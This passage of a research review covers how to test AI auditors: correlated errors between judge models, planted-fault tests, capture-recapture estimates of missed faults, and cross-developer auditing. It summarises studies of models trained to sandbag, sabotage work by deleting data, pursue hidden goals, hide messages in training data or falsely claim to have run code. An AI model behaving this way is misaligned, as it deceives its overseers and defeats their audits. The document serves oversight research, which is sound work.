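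Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because the judges also tended to resemble the better models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, which means similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

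A second experiment trained stronger models on examples labelled by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when the two were less similar (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). Controlling for the gap in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. The result is indirect evidence for choosing an auditor unlike the model it audits, because it suggests that models with different errors have learned different things. However, the experiment measured how much one model can learn from another, not how well it can find the other's mistakes.

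Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a second benchmark, and the rise was steeper for models tuned to follow instructions. If this trend continues, a more capable auditor could miss fewer problems but share a larger fraction of its misses with the audited system.

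Using a different architecture may reduce shared mistakes, but the evidence is limited. Goel and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned Falcon3 models, one a Transformer and one using the Mamba architecture, with a Llama Transformer of similar accuracy. Error overlap with Llama, measured by CAPA, was 0.173 for the Falcon Transformer and 0.067 for the Falcon Mamba. The researchers conclude that architecture probably matters less than training data and fine-tuning. But the Mamba model's much lower overlap is also consistent with architecture being important, and three models are too few to settle the question.

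### Newer models and other tasks

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. The preprint *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each model chose the better of two responses in 400 cases with a reference answer. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At this accuracy, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors.

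Choosing judges from different developers made little difference to how correlated their errors were. In a larger group that also included three Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different developers and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Among small open-weight judges, pairs from the same family had slightly less correlated errors than other pairs on one dataset, but more correlated errors on another.

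The correlation between the strong judges and the small ones was only 0.07. This supports the finding that overlap is greatest among capable models, although a small model's low accuracy also limits how high the correlation can be.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of common-sense reasoning in 12 recent models, does not contradict the trend that Goel and colleagues found, though its results appear to. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in each of the five least similar pairs. But the study measured similarity by dividing the number of questions that both models failed by the number that either failed, which makes weak models look alike. Two independent models that each fail 80% of questions would score 0.67 on this measure, while two that each fail 20% would score 0.11.

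Models' errors also overlap on tasks that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between repeated estimates by the same model, and 0.59 between estimates by different models. Switching models therefore helped more than asking the same model again, but errors were not noticeably less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family.

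*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than correlated auditing errors would be, because an unexpected event makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction. An auditor looking for a fault that is already present does not face this uncertainty.

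### Hard questions

Neither of the measures above corrects for difficulty, which can make even unrelated models fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much it matters. Garg was also an author of the 2025 leaderboard study. They reanalysed data from both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

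probability of a correct answer = Φ(*a* × ability + *d*)

In this formula, *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues calculated how far each model's results differed from these predictions, then correlated those differences across pairs of models. When they allowed difficulty to vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

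However, the difficulty estimates came from the same models. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation appeared to be almost zero, because any question that all of these models failed counted as hard. As they added models from other developers, correlation between the OpenAI models emerged. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can account for any amount of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data cannot show whether the models share weaknesses or the questions are just hard.

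Other attempts to adjust for difficulty found little effect, but they are not decisive either. Goel and colleagues reported that CAPA was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, and slightly higher for the hardest. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the errors of their small judges, the correlation between the strong judges barely changed (from 0.465 to 0.467). But the low correlation between strong and small judges suggests that they find different questions hard, so this adjustment may have missed much of the difficulty that the strong judges faced.

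A fault that both models miss goes undetected whatever the cause, but another model can help only if the weakness is specific to these two.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer seem to share a mistake. This distorts comparisons of accurate models most, since they make few real errors. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 3% of questions, and two models make independent errors. If each model truly errs on 40% of questions, they give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the expected one third. If each errs on only 5%, they agree on about 89% of such questions. Overlap would seem to rise with capability even though the models share no weakness.

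Wrong keys are common enough for this to matter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the results of 103 models on a set of image benchmarks. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the apparent errors were on images that reviewers or judge models had flagged as mislabelled. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the percentage of bad questions in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, was higher than the error rate reported for leading models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that MMLU-Pro, the source of the Hugging Face questions, also contains wrong keys, and that some of them have carried over into later benchmarks.

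Wrong reference answers probably explain little of the overlap that Goel and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro, where even Llama-3.1-70B answered only about half the questions correctly. They are a greater concern for the newest models. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the reference answers, the average correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. But they tested small judges, which were wrong in more than a third of cases. For two judges that each err independently in 5% of choices between two answers, a correlation of about 0.33 would appear if just 3% of the reference answers were wrong. Some of the 0.56 correlation between the leading models could therefore come from wrong reference answers.

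Agreement between models cannot show which answer keys are wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), the image-reading models all contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions. Some of these keys may be wrong, but when two models were both wrong according to the key, they also chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the questions. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a hand check of three disputed questions found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one. A tester should therefore have a person check the questions on which both models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, of which there are only six in the worked example.

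### From exam questions to audits

Multiple-choice questions also create agreement in ways that most audits don't. Test writers make wrong options tempting, and if one is much more tempting than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by replacing the flat one-third rate with a separate expected rate for each question, based on how often other models' wrong answers coincide.

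Models may also favour a particular answer letter when they are unsure. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, detected this by changing the order of the options, although the effect depended mainly on one very small model among the 24 tested. An auditor reading code has no answer letters or list of possible faults to choose from, so it may overlook a vulnerability it would have recognised in a list. Multiple-choice results do not show how often that happens.

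Answering a question is different from checking someone else's answer. An auditor may recognise a mistake that it would have made itself, because checking can be easier than solving. It may also accept a mistake that it would not have made, such as when the audited system gives a persuasive explanation. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as a key to grade other models, which left out both possibilities. The free-text experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to an audit because its judges assessed other models' answers, but it measured average scores rather than which errors the judges overlooked.

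Overlap between two models' benchmark errors is useful mainly as an early warning. If it is high on questions from the relevant field, that is a reason to test a candidate auditor more closely or consider another. Low overlap is weaker evidence that the auditor is suitable, since the two models may still miss the same vulnerabilities. Overlap can also be low because the auditor is less capable and makes many additional errors.

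A more direct test uses mistakes the audited system has already made in the kind of work under audit, such as confirmed bugs in code it wrote. The tester gives the auditor this work without revealing the mistakes, mixes in sound work to measure false alarms, and counts how many mistakes the auditor finds. If it finds 30 out of 50, it has missed 40% of the known mistakes. It probably misses a larger share of all the system's mistakes, because the test leaves out any that escaped every earlier check.

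## Testing an auditor on faults planted in advance

The tester plants faults in otherwise sound work, runs the auditor without telling it where they are, and compares its findings with the list of planted faults. The planted faults can include kinds that every earlier check would have missed. To look for a shared blind spot, the tester also has the audited system search the same work and counts the faults that both systems miss.

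The test should measure both recall, the share of planted faults the auditor catches, and the false-flag rate, the share of sound items it wrongly flags. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained two models to sandbag, or score lower on a test than they could, and gave three sound models harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives. The human auditors at first flagged all three sound models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. Without the sound models, the test would not have shown that three of the auditors' four flags were wrong.

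### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses which classes of fault to plant. The tester can base some of them on the components that the auditor shares with the audited system. For instance, if both use a tool that stops reading files after a certain length, the tester should plant some faults beyond that point.

Each test item should contain about as many faults as real work does. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code with several vulnerabilities per file. The models tended to stop after finding a few. In one programming language, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file contained one, but only 39% when each contained nine.

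After planting the faults, the tester checks that they are there. An ordinary test can usually confirm a bug in code, but a behaviour trained into a model is harder to confirm. In the sandbagging game, the red team included a password that restored a model's full performance. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task, which showed that it could do the task.

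Planting faults can also introduce others by accident. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 models for *AuditBench*, then discovered that an error in the training data had taught some of them to invent replies from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, so they retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An auditor that reported the invented replies would have found a real fault but received no credit for it.

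The auditor must not see the answer key, and neither should the people who write its instructions. The tester must also decide beforehand what counts as finding a fault. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), which used models with hidden preferences, the auditor had to name the preference, such as "preference for owls". A report that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. However, the auditor was told to look for some kind of preference, which is more than an auditor would know in practice.

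One run is not enough to test an auditor, because some misses are random. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models searched for 95 real software vulnerabilities. On average, a single pass found 68% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in four passes. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that, across pairs of identical scans, a single scan found on average between 68% and 91% of what the pair found, depending on the model. Misses that recur in every run are the most likely to be systematic.

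Finally, the tester calculates recall separately for each class of fault. Suppose an auditor finds all 20 planted faults in each of four classes and none of the 20 in a fifth. Its overall recall is 80%, and the tester could not tell from that figure alone that the auditor may be blind to an entire class. Even within a class, a small number of faults gives only a rough estimate of recall. An auditor that finds none of 20 faults probably has a recall below 14% for that class. To be 95% confident that recall is above 90%, the tester would need to plant at least 29 faults and the auditor would need to find them all.

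### Searching for hidden behaviours

Several experiments have planted faults in models rather than in code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), teams of people investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it. People can't repeat such an investigation once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds.

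Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such auditors. The first could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal computations. It found the hidden goal from the 2025 game in 13% of runs. It often became fixed on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so success rates on an unfamiliar model may be lower.

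Anthropic's second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures mostly involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent had to find behaviours that nobody had specified. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

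AuditBench, a larger test, covers 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They instilled the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

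| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri with its default seed instructions | 30.9% |
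| Altering the model's internal computations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to write many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to use a helpful tool or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. For example, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

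These averages hide large differences between behaviours. Petri's transcripts slightly lowered the overall success rate, but with them the auditor identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. The averages alone make Petri look slightly harmful because they don't show that it changed which faults the auditor found.

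The auditor easily found behaviours that appeared in most conversations, such as flattery, but often missed those that depended on a particular context. Sheshadri and colleagues list three that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out: favouring Russia, inserting hidden messages into training data for other models, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely posed as an Anthropic researcher. But when it had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and identified the positive-feedback behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four versions.

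The method of planting also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A recall figure from one method of planting may not apply to another. AuditBench also has no sound models, so it can't provide a false-flag rate. Allowing the auditor ten guesses makes success easier.

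In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor based on Petri exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and average scores. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly. The test was meant to be easy, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did.

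The automated auditor's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the auditor condensed thousands of transcripts into one report, because all five models often misbehaved in lesser ways. An auditor's recall therefore depends on which of its outputs the tester scores. If the people who decide on a release will read only the final report, the tester should score that report.

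None of these experiments compared auditors from different families on the same models, so they can't show whether an unrelated auditor would have found what the first one missed. In AuditBench, the auditor and the audited models came from different developers, but Claude models wrote the conversations and documents used to instil the behaviours. This may have helped Claude Haiku 4.5 guess what to look for. In the sabotage experiment, the audited models were all Claude models, and the auditor probably was too, since Anthropic used the same settings as in its pre-release audits.

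### Estimating the faults that neither auditor found

A planted-fault test measures recall on the planted faults, but it does not count the real faults that remain in the work. Capture-recapture estimates this number from the overlap between two auditors' findings. Biologists use the method to estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections, and *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists it among the most common inspection metrics. The formula is

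estimated total = faults found by A × faults found by B ÷ faults found by both

Suppose auditor A finds 30 faults, auditor B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. B has found 18 of A's 30 faults, or 60%. If B is as likely to find a fault that A missed as one that A found, then B's 24 faults are 60% of the total, so the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the auditors have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so 4 remain undiscovered.

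Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose there are really 60 faults. A has then found 50% of them and B 40%, and if their misses were unrelated, they would have only 12 faults in common. They have 18 in common because they tend to find and miss the same faults. Neither has found the remaining 24 faults, which is six times the estimate.

The size of the error depends on the covariance of the auditors' findings, which is the same as the covariance of their misses. If *N* is the true total, *p* and *q* are the auditors' recalls and *c* is the covariance, they are expected to have *N* × (*pq* + *c*) faults in common. Substituting this into the formula gives

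estimated total ≈ *N* × *pq* ÷ (*pq* + *c*)

In the example, *pq* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and *c* is 0.1, so the estimate is 60 × 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 40. The auditors' findings alone cannot reveal the problem, because the same three counts fit many different totals:

| True number of faults | Faults that neither auditor found | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 60 | 24 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.55 |

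A correlation of 0.41 is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 between leading models used as judges. Two auditors that mostly agree may therefore have missed many more faults than the formula estimates. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes the same relationship in human inspections, where a high overlap between inspectors produces a low estimate of the total number of faults.

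*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a known number of faults to compare with such an estimate. Five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for errors in 50 bioinformatics tasks used to test AI agents. Experts had separately revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Each model exactly identified 8 to 13 of the issues, and together they identified 20.

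If the models' misses had been independent, only about one issue would have escaped all five, but four did. The published counts imply that the ten pairs of models had between 58 and 61 matches in total, compared with about 46 expected if their misses were independent. Applying the two-auditor formula to the pooled pairs gives an estimate of 18 or 19 issues, fewer than the five models found together. The numbers are small, and some of the excess overlap may come from issues that were hard for every model. If findings that pointed only to the right area also count, just one issue escaped all five.

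More elaborate versions of capture-recapture allow some faults to be harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes several that use how many faults one, two or more testers found. One common version, Chao's estimator, squares the number of faults that exactly one auditor found, divides it by twice the number that exactly two found, and adds the total already found. In the bioinformatics audit, these numbers were 5 and 4, so the estimate is 20 + 5² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 23, close to the true 24. With so few issues, the estimate could easily have been further off. No version can count a class of faults that every auditor always misses, because those faults never appear in the data.

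Planted faults can help correct the estimate. If the two auditors in the first example together find 30 of 50 planted faults, their combined recall is 60%. The 36 real faults they found would then be 60% of the total, so the estimated total is 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60. This calculation doesn't require the auditors' misses to be independent, but the planted faults must be as hard to find as the real ones.

Another approach is to estimate how likely users are to encounter an undiscovered fault. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the number of random encounters with the software. If 5 faults have each appeared once in 1,000 encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves a new fault is about 0.5%. In simulations, the average estimate was never too low. However, the calculation assumes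 that someone recognises every fault that appears, so if an auditor model checks the encounters, its blind spots will lower the estimate.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to planted-fault testing is that testers plant only faults they can think of. If they overlook a class of faults that the auditor also misses, the auditor may have perfect recall on the test. This is more likely when a model related to the auditor generates the faults, because it may not generate the ones the auditor would miss.

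Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave clear traces in a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to detect than one that developed during ordinary training. But in the sandbagging game by Taylor and colleagues, the red team designed its models to defeat the auditors, so these models may have been harder to detect than ones that learned to sandbag by accident.

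The overlap between models can also differ between planted and real faults. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on repairing vulnerabilities and found that they often repaired the same real ones but seldom the same artificial ones. This was partly because the artificial ones were harder to repair. Repairing a vulnerability is also a different task from finding it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two auditors will miss the same planted faults as often as they miss the same real ones.

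These problems weaken the evidence from a good result more than from a bad one. Repeatedly missing a class of realistic planted faults demonstrates a weakness, but an auditor that finds them all may still have a blind spot elsewhere. The test is therefore better for rejecting an auditor, or for choosing a second one to cover a known weakness, than for certifying that an audit is complete.

Testers can also use real faults that someone else has found. In *HoF-Bench*, ten models each made four runs with background information about the code. Together, these forty runs found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and every model missed the other 11. But AI systems had originally discovered all 95, so the test contains none that every AI system would miss. The issues in the bioinformatics tasks are better in this respect because experts found them independently of the auditors.

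Even so, the experts' list was incomplete. The reference solution to one task removed two samples, although the instructions did not mention this. All five models flagged the discrepancy, but the experts had not recorded it. A tester who relied on the experts' list would have counted this finding as a false flag. When real faults serve as the answer key, testers should check an auditor's unexpected findings before calculating its false-flag rate.

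Sometimes the testers know what behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. For such cases, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train the audited model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns to show it everywhere more readily than a model without it.

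Kane and colleagues tested this on five pairs of models, one with a hidden behaviour and one without. Ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish the two models, but the training did for every pair. It also worked on seven AuditBench models when the examples were only related to the planted behaviour, so the tester's guess did not have to be exact.

The method also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found, through a large search of prompts, that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the model's parameters on examples of this, it showed the behaviour at 64% of the level produced by training all the parameters. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others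 in a realistic audit. To use it, an auditor needs permission to train the model and must still suspect roughly the right behaviour.

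## Choosing an auditor from another developer, or a check that is not a model

When an auditor repeatedly misses a class of planted faults, one option is cross-auditing, in which a model from one developer or lineage audits a system from another. The outside model may find the missed faults because its weaknesses differ from the audited system's, or because it is better at auditing. In the second case, a stronger model from the same developer might do just as well. Most studies change the developer and the capability together, so they can't fully separate the two explanations.

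Another option is a deterministic check, a test run by ordinary code that gives the same result each time. Because it uses no trained model, it shares no training with the audited system, but it finds only the kinds of faults its programmer wrote it to find.

### Adding a second review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. The single-author preprint used 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each, or 150 in total. Four of the ten review methods also used Opus 4.6. The other six used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash, with or without the original request. Song ran each method three times on every piece, for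 900 sessions in total, and used a program to compare the findings with the list of planted errors.

The main comparison combined two rounds of reviews, with one session per piece in each round:

| Two rounds of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions, then GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). In both pairs, the first round by Opus 4.6 found 56 errors. A second round by Opus 4.6 added 8, while a second round by GPT-5.4 added 29.

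However, GPT-5.4 also did better on its own. Its round found 64 errors, while the other two rounds by Opus 4.6 found 37 and 29. So part of the gain came from adding a better review, regardless of which model wrote it. Song also notes that this mixed pair was among the best of the possible pairs. Across all pairs, the mixed ones found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and those made up of two Opus 4.6 rounds found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

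Song compared the mixed pair with two rounds by GPT-5.4 to see how much the difference between models mattered. On the 29 pieces with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and GPT-5.4 found 76. The 4.1-percentage-point gain could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from −2.1 to 10.3. The experiment therefore shows that adding GPT-5.4 was better than repeating Opus 4.6, but not that a mixed pair is better than using GPT-5.4 twice.

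Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. In the main comparison, they had 65 misses in common, while about 54 would be expected if their misses were unrelated. The error correlation was about 0.31. GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Opus 4.6 had missed.

Song scored single reviews with F1, which combines recall with the share of findings that are correct. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, both below the 28.6% that Opus 4.6 scored in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, but its lead over Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant.

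Results also varied with the kind of work. On code, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, every method that used an outside model scored higher than every method that used Opus 4.6. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are a reason to compare auditors on the kind of work they will audit.

Outside models can also raise false alarms about things they don't know. Song attributes 187 of the models' 1,995 false findings to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the model claimed that a tool or feature did not exist. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.

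The study has several weaknesses. Opus 4.6 planted the errors as well as reviewing the work, so the test may leave out kinds of error that it would not produce. The matching program may have disadvantaged Opus 4.6, because the answer key was in Korean and 20 of the model's 30 first-round reviews were in English. Song could not check the Opus 4.6 records against raw outputs. Song also excluded one round of 30 sessions because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files, and there is no record of which folder it could access, although none of its findings mentioned the answer key.

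Song then repeated the comparison with published results from ReaLMistake, a 2024 test of error detection. Reviews by two different models found only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The models were older and the task was different, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the main result, but it shows that switching models for the second review doesn't always produce a large gain.

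### How the threshold can reverse a comparison

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested CrossAudit, a system that will not run if its settings list the same developer for the model that writes the work and the model that audits it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Dong classified a program as faulty if it passed the tests shown to the model but failed a larger hidden set, and as sound if it passed both. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read 110 faulty and 150 sound programs eight times each without seeing the hidden tests.

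A program counted as flagged if any reading reported a fault serious enough to block it. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average, and eight readings together flagged 30.0% (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%). The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the sound programs (10.1% to 22.3%). The eighth reading still raised the share of faulty programs flagged by about two percentage points, so further readings would probably have flagged more of them.

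Haiku 4.5 wrote 910 sound programs and only 110 faulty ones. If GPT-5.6 Terra had audited them all and flagged programs at the same rates, it would have flagged about 33 faulty programs and 146 sound ones. Some flags on sound programs may identify real faults that the hidden tests don't cover, but this seems rare. In a repeat of the audit, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 20 of the 150 sound programs. The findings on nine of them contained no usable input. Dong ran the other 11 on inputs mentioned in the findings, and two gave a different result from the reference solution while nine gave the same result.

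Dong also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, a stronger model from the same developer as Haiku 4.5. At the normal threshold it flagged only 4 of the 110 faulty programs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. This looks like strong evidence for cross-auditing until minor findings count too:

| Auditor | What counted as a flag | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
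| GPT-5.6 Terra | Serious findings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Serious findings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with one more instruction | Serious findings | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Under the looser rule, Sonnet 4.6 flagged far more faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra, though it also flagged more programs without faults. It had often reported an issue in a faulty program but not rated the issue as serious. Dong chose the looser rule after seeing the data and did not check whether these minor findings described the actual fault. Still, because the result reversed, we can't tell from the first comparison which model is better at finding faults.

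Repeated readings also favoured GPT-5.6 Terra. CrossAudit ran Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, but could not set a temperature for GPT-5.6 Terra. Seven extra readings therefore raised recall by 19.3 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and by 3.0 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap between them was 10.1 points after one reading and 26.4 after eight.

Adding one sentence that told GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests do not cover doubled its recall and more than doubled its false-flag rate (last row of the table). Its results were then close to those of Sonnet 4.6 with the looser rule, at roughly 60% recall and 35% false flags. Dong did not test the two auditors at matched false-flag rates, so the similarity doesn't prove that they are equally good. But changing the instruction or the threshold affected recall at least as much as changing the developer.

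A second experiment gives clearer support for using an outside auditor, but it doesn't establish that the benefit came from choosing another developer's model. Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for steps in scientific research problems, and scientists' own tests identified 81 faulty programs and 150 sound ones. GPT-5.6 Terra and Haiku 4.5 then audited these programs without seeing any tests. When the task described the step to be solved, one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the sound ones. Eight readings by Haiku 4.5 flagged about 26% of the faulty programs and 18.0% of the sound ones. The outside auditor therefore caught more than twice as many faulty programs at a similar false-flag rate. But Haiku 4.5 was checking programs it wrote itself, and it is also a weaker model than Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 Terra may have done better because it was more capable, because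 its weaknesses were different, or both.

An auditor from any developer needs an accurate description of what it is checking. In an earlier version of this experiment, the task description covered the whole research problem, although each program solved only one step. GPT-5.6 Terra then flagged 68.7% of the sound programs over eight readings, partly because they did not solve the whole problem. Rewriting the description reduced that share to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

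These results also come from a single-author preprint. An AI research agent based on Claude models designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors tested, also reviewed the reports. Models made all the judgements about findings and specifications, but the hidden tests determined which programs were faulty.

### Faults that the specification does not settle

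Changing the auditor may not help if the specification leaves the correct behaviour open. For example, a program may have to return the longest word in a list, with no rule in the specification for ties. If a hidden test accepts only the first of the tied words, a program that returns the last one fails, but an auditor has no basis for calling this a fault.

Such cases were common among the faults the auditors missed. After 20 readings by three models, 57 of Dong's 110 faulty Python programs remained unflagged. Two AI raters agreed that the specification did not settle the expected result for 44 of those 57. Forty readings by five models, including some by GPT-5.6 Terra with the extra instruction, left 32 programs unflagged, and the share of unsettled cases was almost the same, at 25 of 32. The raters' judgments are weak evidence, because one rater was the agent that ran the study and the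 other was one of the auditors.

Dong also tried clarifying the specifications. A model received the inputs on which a program failed, but not the expected results, and added one rule to the specification. GPT-5.6 Terra then read 32 programs again with the new text and correctly described the fault in 9 of them. It described none correctly when the specification was unchanged or had irrelevant text of the same length added instead. The nine programs came from only five problems, and a test that allowed for this gave a *p*-value of 0.06.

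The added rule helped only when it was correct. It contradicted the hidden tests for 23 of the 32 programs, and the auditor identified none of the faults in those programs. People who set up an audit should therefore settle ambiguous requirements with whoever wrote the specification, because a model may guess the missing rule incorrectly.

### Five planted defects and four developers

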